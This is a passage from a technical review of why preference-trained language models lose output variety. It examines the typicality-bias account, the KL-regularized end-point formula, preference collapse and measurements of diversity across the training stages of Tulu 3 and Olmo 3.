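Quality also complicates the older curves. Ratings rose at first because the text was turning from gibberish into sense, and preferring sense is not a bias. The location of the peak in GPT-2's results is a poor guide to current models, whose most likely answers are usually fluent. The likelihood trap has not disappeared, though. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) present a new sampling method partly as a way to avoid it.

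### Lay raters, experts and AI judges

HelpSteer's raters were contractors who had passed an English assessment and a trial on 35 sample answers. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues filtered out programming prompts because their raters lacked the expertise to judge the answers. We can't tell from such raters' scores how a novelist would judge a story or how a comedian would judge a joke.

Experts may show less typicality bias than lay raters. A comedy writer has probably heard the mugging joke too often to enjoy it. An expert can also recognize that an unusual answer is right, while a lay rater may have to go by whether it sounds right. But experts also learn the conventions of their field, and some may penalize answers that depart from them. Comparing expert and lay raters on pairs matched for quality would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so in either of their tests.

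Averages may also conceal disagreement among lay raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that agreement between raters of creative writing can be close to chance, and that a majority vote then depends heavily on which raters were sampled. Suppose 60% of raters pick the more familiar joke 70% of the time, and the other 40% pick it only 40% of the time. The familiar joke wins 58% of comparisons, about the rate in the HelpSteer tests. It could also win 58% if every rater slightly preferred it. A developer could weaken or reverse the bias by recruiting different raters in the first case, but not in the second.

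Ordinary raters value creativity a little. Wang and colleagues calculated that in Open Assistant, a dataset rated by volunteers, an answer's overall quality had a correlation of 0.34 with its creativity and −0.10 with its humour. These figures cover all kinds of requests, including many where a joke would be unwelcome, so they don't show what people want when they ask for one.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 acted as the judge and preferred the likelier answer about 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the people who rated HelpSteer2. GPT-4 might have learned a human bias from its preference training, or it might favour likely text because it is a language model. It is equally possible that GPT-4 and the human raters were both rewarding quality. If so, their agreement is a reason to doubt that human psychology explains the human raters' preference.

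Other research on AI judges is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that AI judges strongly favoured the output of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Most of the judges were older Llama models that are unlikely to have seen such output in training, so familiarity is not an obvious explanation. The paper suggests that the judges were reacting to surface features such as sentence length. It also cites earlier evidence that AI judges favour their own writing. A model generally assigns high probability to its own writing, so this self-preference might be a form of typicality bias, but that is a conjecture.

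The closest parallel is *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), which examines automatic metrics that score how well a picture matches a description. Prototypicality bias is the tendency to favor the prototypical picture even when another one fits the description better. Favoring typicality over accuracy is a more serious fault than using typicality to break a tie.

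### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

The evidence for the first premise has changed little since Zhang and colleagues posted three versions of their preprint within ten days in October 2025. Their submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contains the same estimates of alpha. It describes the bias as pervasive across "all human preference data", while the first preprint omits "all". The abstract in the ICML 2026 programme keeps the claim that annotators systematically favour familiar text. Later papers, including *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), cite the work, but no one appears to have published an independent replication of the HelpSteer regression.

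A better test would compare answers that differ in typicality but match in everything else that raters care about, which is hard to arrange. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers, found that length had the strongest association with ratings and that relevance and coherence also mattered. The answers would have to match on all three, as well as on correctness and format.

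One approach is to rewrite answers so that only one trait changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI judges for other biases in a similar way, changing an irrelevant feature of an answer while trying to preserve its quality. To test for typicality bias, a researcher could write two versions of a paragraph with the same facts in the same order, one in stock phrases and the other in equally clear but less common wording. Raters would see the two in random order and could declare a tie, which the HelpSteer analysis did not allow for.

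Rewriting is likely to change more than the researcher intends. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters judged the same pairs again after the researchers had regenerated the answers so that the longer one became the shorter. The researchers concede that this doesn't separate a bias toward length from a preference for better content, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may alter quality. Replacing stock phrases could also reduce quality, since people often use common wording because it is clear.

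Jokes and stories pose a further difficulty because they have no independent standard of quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, notes that with open-ended prompts a bias toward a certain style is hard to distinguish from genuine preference. Pairing jokes that a separate group rated equally funny would not solve this if people find familiar jokes funnier, because the ratings would already contain the bias and matching on them would hide it.

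Random exposure would avoid this problem. A researcher could take two jokes that few people know and show one to a random half of the raters and the other to the rest over several days, mixed in with other material. Later, all the raters would choose between the two jokes. Both groups would compare the same texts, so the jokes' quality, length, format and likelihood could not explain a difference between the groups. If each group tended to prefer the joke it had already seen, familiarity would be the cause. This would be a mere-exposure experiment with the kind of text and choice that preference training uses. However, it would test only familiarity with particular jokes. Testing whether raters prefer conventional wording they have never seen before would still require the harder experiment with rewritten text.

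## How training amplifies a small preference

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference training magnifies a small preference for typical answers until one answer displaces the rest. A 57% preference would do little harm if training passed it on unchanged, because an assistant with two equally good jokes would tell the more typical one only 57 times in 100. Their argument uses a few lines of algebra, starting from the formula for the end point of training.

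### From a biased score to a sharper distribution

Zhang and colleagues divide the score that an answer receives into three parts:

score = true utility + alpha × log(base probability) + noise

True utility is how good the answer really is. Base probability is the probability the base model gives to the whole answer, and alpha is the weight of typicality in the ratings. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the middle term, alpha times the logarithm of the base probability, is a deduction that is larger for less likely answers. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt by the same amount.

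They then put this score into the end-point formula, with the base model as the starting model:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(score / beta)

The exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials, so each part of the score becomes a separate factor. The noise factor is the same for every answer and drops out. The typicality factor, exp((alpha / beta) × log(base probability)), is another way of writing the base probability raised to the power alpha/beta. The formula already contains the base probability once, so the exponents add up:

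new probability ∝ (base probability)^gamma × exp(true utility / beta), where gamma = 1 + alpha/beta

If raters have no typicality bias, alpha is 0 and gamma is 1, so only true utility changes the proportions. Any positive alpha raises gamma above 1, which sharpens the distribution by shifting share from unlikely answers to likely ones.

When several answers have the same true utility, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels too. Their new proportions then depend only on their base probabilities and gamma. This is why Zhang and colleagues call typicality a tiebreaker. It has little effect on a multiplication problem, where the right answer has much higher utility than the others, but a large effect on a request for a joke, where many answers are about equally good. They add that near-ties give much the same result as exact ties.

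Suppose a base model asked for a coffee joke produces only four, all equally funny:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Gamma = 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Gamma = 6.7 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.008% |

Gamma is 2 when alpha equals beta. It is 6.7 when alpha is 0.57, the value from the HelpSteer regression, and beta is 0.1. With a gamma of 6.7, the first two jokes start at a ratio of 4 to 3 and end up at nearly 7 to 1. As gamma grows further, the first joke's share approaches 100%.

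An unusual joke can overcome this only by being clearly better. With the same alpha and beta, the fourth joke would become as common as the first only if unbiased raters preferred it to the first about 72% of the time.

Training usually starts from an SFT model, which changes the formula slightly. The SFT model's probability is multiplied by the base model's probability raised to the power alpha/beta. This still pulls toward the response that was most likely under the base model. If SFT had reversed the order of the four jokes, making the first the rarest at 10%, the formula would still raise it to 69%.

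*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same end-point formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model can give keeps a probability above zero. That result doesn't rule out the amplification described here. At a gamma of 6.7, the fourth joke meets that condition but turns up only about once in 12,500 requests, so a user would almost never see it.

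### The units of alpha

The 87% figure does not account for the mismatch between the per-token likelihood used to estimate alpha and the whole-answer likelihood in the formula. In the main text of their first preprint, Zhang and colleagues combined the two without converting one to the other.

The conversion is simple if all the answers have the same length. An alpha estimated per token amounts to a weight of alpha/*n* on a whole answer of *n* tokens, so the exponent becomes

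gamma = 1 + alpha / (beta × *n*)

Zhang and colleagues do not give this version, and the figures that follow from it here are not theirs. With alpha at 0.57 and beta at 0.1, gamma falls from 6.7 to about 1.29 for jokes of 20 tokens, and the first joke's share rises only from 40% to 44%. For answers of 200 tokens, gamma is about 1.03 and the share barely moves. The result also depends heavily on beta, as the first joke's share shows:

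| Beta | Alpha applied to the whole answer | Alpha per token, 20-token jokes | Alpha per token, 200-token jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 40.4% | 40.0% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 44% | 40.4% |
| 0.01 | Over 99% | 71% | 44% |
| 0.001 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 71% |

This table has no single realistic row. Published experiments use values of beta from 1 down to about 0.001, and the value means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

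With the right units, the amplification nearly vanishes for these four jokes, partly because each makes up a large share of the base model's output, so they hardly differ per token. For 20-token jokes, the gap in average log-likelihood between the first and the fourth is only 0.07. In the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness, the standard deviation of the gap was about 0.6. A gap of that size multiplies the odds that raters will prefer the more typical answer by 1.42. At a beta of 0.1, training raises that factor to the tenth power, so the more typical answer becomes about 33 times as frequent relative to the other as it was before, regardless of the answers' length.

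A more realistic base model would produce one famous joke and countless new ones. Suppose it produces the famous joke once in 1,000 requests, and otherwise produces a new 20-token joke with an average log-likelihood of −2 per token. Each new joke is extremely improbable, but together they make up 99.9% of the output. The famous joke's average log-likelihood is about −0.35 per token, because the model predicts most of its words with near certainty. If all the jokes are equally funny, the converted formula raises the famous joke's share of the output from 0.1% to about 93% with a beta of 0.1, but only to about 0.26% with a beta of 1.

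So an exponent of 1.29 can produce either almost no change or a near-total collapse, depending on how the base model spreads its probability. The conversion removes the pull toward one answer over another when both are about equally predictable word by word, but a strong pull remains toward answers that are much more predictable than the rest, such as a memorized joke.

This second example has its own weakness because it assumes that raters' preference keeps growing linearly as text becomes more predictable. The gap between the famous joke and the new ones is 1.65 per token, nearly three standard deviations in HelpSteer, and few pairs in the data differ by that much. Earlier studies found that ratings fall when text becomes too predictable. If raters are tired of the famous joke, its advantage could disappear or reverse.

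Refitting alpha to whole-answer likelihoods would make the units match, but those likelihoods mostly reflect length, so the regression would have trouble separating a preference for typical text from a preference for short answers. Zhang and colleagues do not address the units in the abstracts of their later versions. Until someone measures alpha on the scale the formula uses, the derivation can establish only the direction of the effect, not its size.

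### When a majority becomes near-unanimity

The formula magnifies any difference in score, whatever its cause. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, described a version of this more than a year before Zhang and colleagues wrote about typicality. They call it "preference collapse" when a model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer.

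Xiao and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the possible answers. If 70% of raters prefer coffee, they want the model to suggest coffee about 70% of the time. They want this kind of match only for prompts where the answer depends on personal taste or opinion. If the starting model suggests both drinks equally often, standard training with beta below 1 amplifies the raters' preference, because the end-point formula raises their odds to the power 1/beta. At a beta of 0.1, odds of 7 to 3 become almost 4,800 to 1, and the model suggests coffee more than 99% of the time. This would happen even if "tea" were the more typical answer, because the formula favors whichever drink most raters chose.

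The starting model can have a similar effect even when beta is 1, because the formula then multiplies the starting model's odds by the raters' odds. If the starting model suggests coffee 80% of the time and 70% of raters prefer it, the trained model suggests it about 90% of the time. If the starting model suggests coffee 99% of the time, the trained model still suggests it about 98% of the time, even if 70% of raters prefer tea. A perfect reward model would not fix this imbalance, which comes from the KL penalty keeping the trained model close to a starting model that never reflected the raters' tastes.

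Xiao and colleagues tested whether starting models are this lopsided by generating two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two fairly small open-weight models, and comparing the answers' probabilities. In most pairs, one answer was overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, since the probability of a text shrinks roughly exponentially as it gets longer.

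If this point about length is right, the measurement is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems. A particular long answer recommending tea may be millions of times less probable than a short one recommending coffee, even if the model recommends tea half the time, spread across a huge number of wordings. Comparing the probabilities of two particular texts cannot show how often the model recommends each drink.

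Xiao and colleagues also concede that a small beta may do less damage in practice than in theory. Real reward models are imperfect, and dividing their scores by beta may bring the scores closer to the raters' true preferences.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With the right weight on the bonus, training ends with each answer's probability proportional to exp(score), so a 70% preference for coffee produces coffee 70% of the time. A typicality bias would remain, but training would no longer amplify it. If raters preferred the more typical of two jokes 59% of the time, the model would tell that joke 59 times for every 41 times it told the other.

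The pure form of the method failed on real text. Without a KL penalty, nothing kept the model's output sensible, and the reward model did not reliably give nonsense low scores. One sample answer was the word "thank" repeated dozens of times. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the others. This reduced the gap between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

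However, matching the raters' proportions made the output less varied in the Llama-2-7B comparison behind the 29% figure. Entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their method may concentrate the model on the answers above the likelihood cut-off. Preference matching may therefore not help a developer who wants more varied jokes.

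### An objective that asks for one answer

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, published at ICLR 2026) argues more generally that training with a reward and a KL penalty amounts to moving the model toward the target distribution described by the end-point formula. If that target has a single peak, collapse is the correct solution to the training objective, and a better optimizer would only make it more reliable.

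GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the target often does have a single peak. One is that a small difference in reward becomes an exponentially large difference in probability. With a beta of 0.001, their example of a low value, scoring just 0.01 higher than a rival multiplies an answer's frequency relative to that rival by about 22,000. Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so an accidental difference far too small for any rater to notice could decide which joke the assistant tells.

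The other reason is that when answers have exactly equal rewards, training keeps their relative frequencies the same as in the starting model, and lowering beta doesn't change this. For example, if SFT has already made one joke dominant among equally rewarded jokes, it stays dominant.

This second point explains why variety fails to return, but not how a varied model becomes narrow. Four jokes that start at 40, 30, 20 and 10% and receive equal rewards will keep those proportions at the end point. Something else must have narrowed the starting model or made the scores differ. Typicality bias could be what made them differ. In that case, Zhang and colleagues explain why equally good answers get different scores, and GX-Chen and colleagues explain why a small difference matters so much.

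GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by adjusting the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a good answer that the starting model produces often as an anchor and raises the reward of good answers that it produces rarely. For example, if the starting model produces one joke 10% of the time and an equally rewarded joke 40% of the time, making them equally common requires a bonus of beta × log(4) for the rarer joke, or about 0.14 points when beta is 0.1. The resulting target gives the same probability to every answer that counts as good, so typicality bias could affect only which answers count as good. They report that MARA made language models, and a model that designs chemicals, more varied without loss of quality.

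Other researchers blame the training process. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just produced, so an answer that appears more often gets more reinforcement. Suppose the mugging joke makes up 40% of the samples, an equally good cold-brew joke makes up 10%, and the rest are poor. The mugging joke receives its reward four times as often, so it becomes more common in the next round and gets still more reinforcement. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) calls this a "rich-get-richer" loop.

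*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loop to the goal of maximizing average reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. A rare joke then earns a larger reward each time it appears, which offsets its rarity. Without a KL penalty, each answer's probability should end up proportional to its reward, so equally good jokes should become equally common.

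### Right-or-wrong rewards

Some training involves no raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, and gives it 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a paradox in which a model trained this way usually becomes more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but often becomes less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The model has apparently lost some alternative approaches that used to succeed occasionally. Typicality bias in the rewards cannot be the reason, because the program scores only correctness.

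Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with no KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives a hundred different correct answers, so the reward gives the model no incentive to stay varied. A KL penalty should solve this. As the penalty's weight, beta, approaches zero, the end point of training approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with all its incorrect answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. This model would be fully accurate and as varied as accuracy allows.

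A real language model may not be able to represent the filtered model. It can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because it only has to memorize a single sequence of tokens. To produce every correct answer in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices across the whole text, which in some cases no model that writes one token at a time can do. Training then moves the model toward the best distribution it can represent. With a small beta, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favours a model that repeats a few safe answers.

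Dymetman demonstrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. When the trained model picks the last digit, it has access only to the middle one, so it can't directly compare the last digit with the first. It can still produce a correct sequence by using the same digit all three times.

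As beta fell, the model used this trick more. At a beta of 0.5, it produced 000 in 37% of cases and spread the rest of its output over many other sequences. At 0.2, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222. At 0.1, 97% was 000 alone. The filtered model would have produced the six correct sequences that aren't a single repeated digit about 49% of the time.

Dymetman points out that the same handicapped model could have come much closer to the filtered model if training had aimed at it directly. But one of the two alternatives he calculated was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. In this example, the model had to lose much of its variety to become accurate. A model without the handicap, which could see both earlier digits, still collapsed at small values of beta, because training drove it to one correct answer before it could learn the others. Starting from a model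 already trained with a moderate beta substantially reduced the collapse.

Dymetman's remedy is to use the filtered model as the target and a measure of distance that penalizes missing answers. KL divergence has two forms, depending on the direction in which it is measured. The reverse form, which standard training uses, penalizes a model heavily for producing text that the target rarely produces, but only lightly for leaving out some of what the target produces. The forward form penalizes omissions heavily. Dymetman cites experiments in which measures closer to the forward form kept more variety but lost some precision.

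*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also blames reverse KL, and adds a training term that matches the model's output to the distribution of rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues find that both reverse and forward KL can lead to collapse, but they consider a different change. They replace the reverse KL penalty with a forward one and leave the rest of the objective alone, which produces a new target that may also have a single peak. Dymetman instead fixes a varied target before choosing how to measure the distance to it. The direction of the divergence matters mainly when the model can't reach the target. If it can, both directions have their minimum at the target, so only the target's shape matters.

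### Telling the causes apart

These mechanisms can all operate in the same training run, and Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as making the algorithmic causes worse. A collapsed assistant is therefore not evidence for any one of them. However, they have different implications for which answers win and what would stop the collapse.

A researcher could take answers that independent judges consider equally good and calculate how much each one's share grew during preference training. If typicality bias is responsible for the gains, the answers that were more likely under the base model should gain the most. Under preference collapse alone, the majority's choice should win, even when it is the less likely answer. If scores tie exactly and training reaches its end point, no answer's share should grow.

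The rich-get-richer loop complicates this test because it also favours answers that are already common. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help separate the two effects. If two jokes start out almost equally common, chance should decide which one the loop favours, so different runs should sometimes end with different jokes. Typicality bias should favour the same joke every time, as long as one is clearly more predictable per token.

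Changing the reward would be a more direct test. A developer could train two models from the same starting point with the same beta and optimizer, using the ordinary reward for one and that reward minus the estimated typicality term for the other. If the second model kept much more of its variety, typicality in the reward would be a major cause of the collapse. If it collapsed almost as much, the objective or the training process would be the better explanation. The developer would also have to check quality, because the estimate of alpha probably includes some of the raters' preference for clear writing, so subtracting the term could increase variety by making the answers worse.

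Varying beta should also be informative, because in the formula a smaller beta strengthens typicality bias and preference collapse but doesn't change the proportions of answers with equal scores. However, Kirk and colleagues found less variety under a heavier KL penalty, the opposite of what the formula predicts for any model trained from a varied starting point. This is a problem for every account that depends on the end-point formula. Unfinished training or the choice of diversity measure may explain the result, but either way, a gamma calculated from alpha and beta is an unreliable guide to how narrow a real assistant will be.

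## At which stage of training the variety is lost

If raters' preference for familiar text is the main cause of mode collapse, a model should lose most of its variety during preference optimization. On the simplest reading of the theory, SFT should reduce variety much less, because it doesn't use ratings. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can measure where the loss occurs. Zhang and colleagues made this measurement, and their result fits their theory less well than one would expect.

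### Poems from Tulu 3

Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built from the base model Llama 3.1 70B by applying SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They had the models continue poems and scored the diversity of the continuations with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the similarity between pairs of continuations and subtracted it from 100%. A score of 0% would mean that every continuation was essentially the same.

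The base model scored 45.4%. The model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO when given an ordinary request for a single poem. SFT therefore accounts for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost, or about 71%. Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on the second drop. They remark that a model needs SFT to follow instructions, which is true but doesn't connect the first drop, and so most of the loss, to ratings.

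Counting in points may understate the effect of DPO, because it started from a model that had already lost more than half its variety. SFT left 46% of the base model's diversity, and DPO left 52% of what remained, so each stage roughly halved the score. The points matter more to a user who wants varied poems, but the proportions better show how strongly each stage narrows the model it receives, and by that measure DPO is nearly as powerful as SFT. The experiment is consistent with a substantial effect of preference data, but not with the claim that it caused most of the loss in this model.

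### Comparing a base model with an assistant

The figure for SFT is also less certain than the figure for DPO, because the base model and the SFT model do different things with a prompt. Given the opening of a poem, a base model might write a note about the poet or a reader's comment instead of more verse. Such text adds to the variety measured with an embedding model, although losing it would not matter to a user who wanted a poem. The SFT and DPO models are both trained to do what the user asks, so the drop in variety between them is easier to interpret.

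In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used tasks with checkable answers to compare the loss of diversity among all of a model's answers with the loss among only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only about a tenth of the apparent loss remained once they excluded wrong answers. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey constraints such as a required format, most of it remained. Poems have no correct answer, so a similar correction would require readers to discard continuations that aren't poems.

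The format of the request is another difference. A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Developers typically use one throughout SFT, so the markers could become a cue for the assistant's habitual way of answering. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The price of format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that chat templates cause diversity to collapse, and Zhang and colleagues cite it for a similar point about creativity. If so, some of the loss that researchers attribute to SFT in stage-by-stage tests comes from the format of their requests to the tuned model. They could measure how much by asking the same SFT model for poems with and without the template, changing nothing else.

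The wording of the request also affects diversity. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tulu 3 models for several poems with their probabilities, diversity stayed at around 30% at every training stage, nearly three times the 10.8% measured for an ordinary request after DPO. The lower score therefore reflects the model's default behavior rather than the full range of poems it can still write.

### Different routes to the same low diversity

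Karouzos and colleagues ran a much broader test on the 7-billion-parameter models in Olmo 3, another family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summarization, maths, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. For each prompt they drew 16 answers from every version, always at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

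The versions belong to three lineages that share a base model:

- Think learned in SFT from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT model and received a further round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through the same two later stages.
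- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in four ways. Their main measure, like that of Zhang and colleagues, uses embeddings to compare how similar the answers are in meaning. The second, the Vendi score, converts those similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, from 1 if all 16 answers are the same to 16 if they are unrelated. The third counts distinct sequences of words, adjusted for length, and the fourth estimates how often answers contradict rather than imply one another.

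The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score. The Instruct figures for SFT cover the change from the base model to the end of the second SFT round.

| Lineage and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
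| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Instruct, algebra | −10 | −42 | −9 | 39% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data, with narrow data from two teachers causing a steep fall at SFT and broader data moving the sharpest drop to DPO. The claim about broader data is too strong. DPO reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think, but even in Instruct the average loss was larger at SFT, and DPO caused the larger loss on only six of the 15 tasks.

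Those six tasks are not well suited to testing the typicality account, which predicts the largest effect where many answers are about equally good. They include two sets of maths problems and a test of predicting a program's output, all of which leave little room for different answers. On stories, DPO removed only 18% of the diversity that SFT had left in Instruct, compared with 46% on algebra. Tulu 3's poems fit the prediction better, losing about half of their remaining diversity at DPO. An earlier study of storytelling by Peeperkorn and colleagues also fits better, because it found the steepest drop at DPO, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

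However, Olmo 3 is an imperfect test of a bias in human raters. The Think model's comparisons come from delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. The Instruct model's comparisons also include pairs that a GPT model judged. If human ratings favor familiar text more than these comparisons do, DPO on human ratings could reduce a model's variety more than DPO did in Olmo 3.

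A small loss at DPO also doesn't show that preference optimization is harmless, because Think had little variety left to lose by then. Both lineages ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, so the share of the loss at each stage depends partly on the order of the stages. If DPO could come first, it might remove much of the variety that SFT now removes. Further training doesn't have to reduce diversity this much, since RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average and nearly all of it on stories. But an AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's in only about half of comparisons, while it preferred those of the finished Think and Instruct models in 97%.

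The models lost variety mainly in meaning rather than wording. On stories, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lineages, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to about 0.80. Most of that rise came at SFT, and DPO added a little more. A pull toward the most probable text should also make wording more repetitive, so this result is some evidence that typicality isn't the whole explanation. That evidence is weaker if the base model's low score came from repetition within single texts, which base models sometimes produce.

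Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer directly, to check whether reasoning before answering was suppressing variety. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but in their own results for summaries of Reddit posts, the finished model's embedding diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%, so the extra variety may consist mostly of bad summaries. Even so, the format of an answer can evidently change the measured diversity a great deal.

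### Fine-tuning can also make a model more varied

Instruct's second round of SFT raised average diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The recovery was large on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but slight on stories. Still, the increase shows that SFT doesn't always reduce diversity.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* explains why the direction can vary. It measures diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and compares the model with the population whose answers it is learning to imitate:

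*R* = collision probability of the model / collision probability of the target

A model is too narrow if *R* is above 1 and too varied if *R* is below 1. Suppose people tell four coffee jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. Their collision probability, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.30. A model that tells all four equally often has a collision probability of 0.25, so its *R* is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. A model that tells the first joke 87% of the time and the second 13% has an *R* of about 2.6.

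A model trained on a limited number of examples will have some errors in its probabilities. Averaged over many training runs, their effect on *R* has three parts:

average *R* − 1 = (variance + squared bias + alignment) / collision probability of the target

Variance is how much separately trained copies differ from one another, and squared bias is how far their average is from the target. Neither can be negative, so both push the model toward less variety. Alignment is positive if the average errors add probability to answers that are already common, and negative if they shift it toward rare ones. If alignment is negative enough to outweigh the other two, the model ends up too varied.

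The paper also proves a limit on the error:

|collision probability of the model − collision probability of the target| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the target to the model, which SFT reduces as it fits the examples better. If the divergence is 0.01, for instance, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely learns the distribution of its examples must therefore also learn how varied they are.

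To test this on human data, the researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began too narrow, with a median *R* between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it much narrower, with *R* reaching 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. A similar experiment used accepted human solutions to programming problems and measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. Two models began too varied and two too narrow, and all four moved toward the human level.

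These experiments started from models that were already assistants, so they don't measure what happens when a base model first goes through SFT. Choosing an option in a survey is also much simpler than writing a poem. Still, the results make it hard to blame SFT as a method for the loss of variety. When SFT narrows a model's output, the likely reasons are too few examples or examples that are too similar.

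### One-sided examples and what a model can still do

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested deliberately narrow training data. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers reflecting opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

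All three methods produced what Dierking and colleagues call default collapse, in which a model asked a neutral question nearly always takes the side it was trained on. With SFT, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and it extended to topics that the training had left out. The model took whichever side the researchers had chosen, even when the original model leaned the other way, so a model can collapse onto a position without any typicality bias in its training data.

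The models also became less steerable, meaning less able to take the opposing side when a prompt explicitly told them to. For DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. The models also usually failed at a simpler task, identifying which of two answers expressed the requested value. When Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed Llama models on that identification task alone, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. The similar wording of the two tasks may have helped, but the quick recovery suggests that the models had not lost the ability to take the opposing side.

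This is a controlled experiment with an unusually one-sided signal, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as a description of commercial assistants. It does show a gap in the stage-by-stage studies, which mostly measure default responses. Two models with the same score on an ordinary request for a poem could differ greatly in how well they write an unusual one when asked.

### Bias in the fine-tuning examples

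A defender of the typicality account can reply that SFT examples also reflect human preferences. People write or choose some of them, and others come from models that have already gone through preference training. A taste for familiar text could therefore reduce a model's variety during SFT, before the developer uses any comparisons. This may have happened with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned on highly rated samples.

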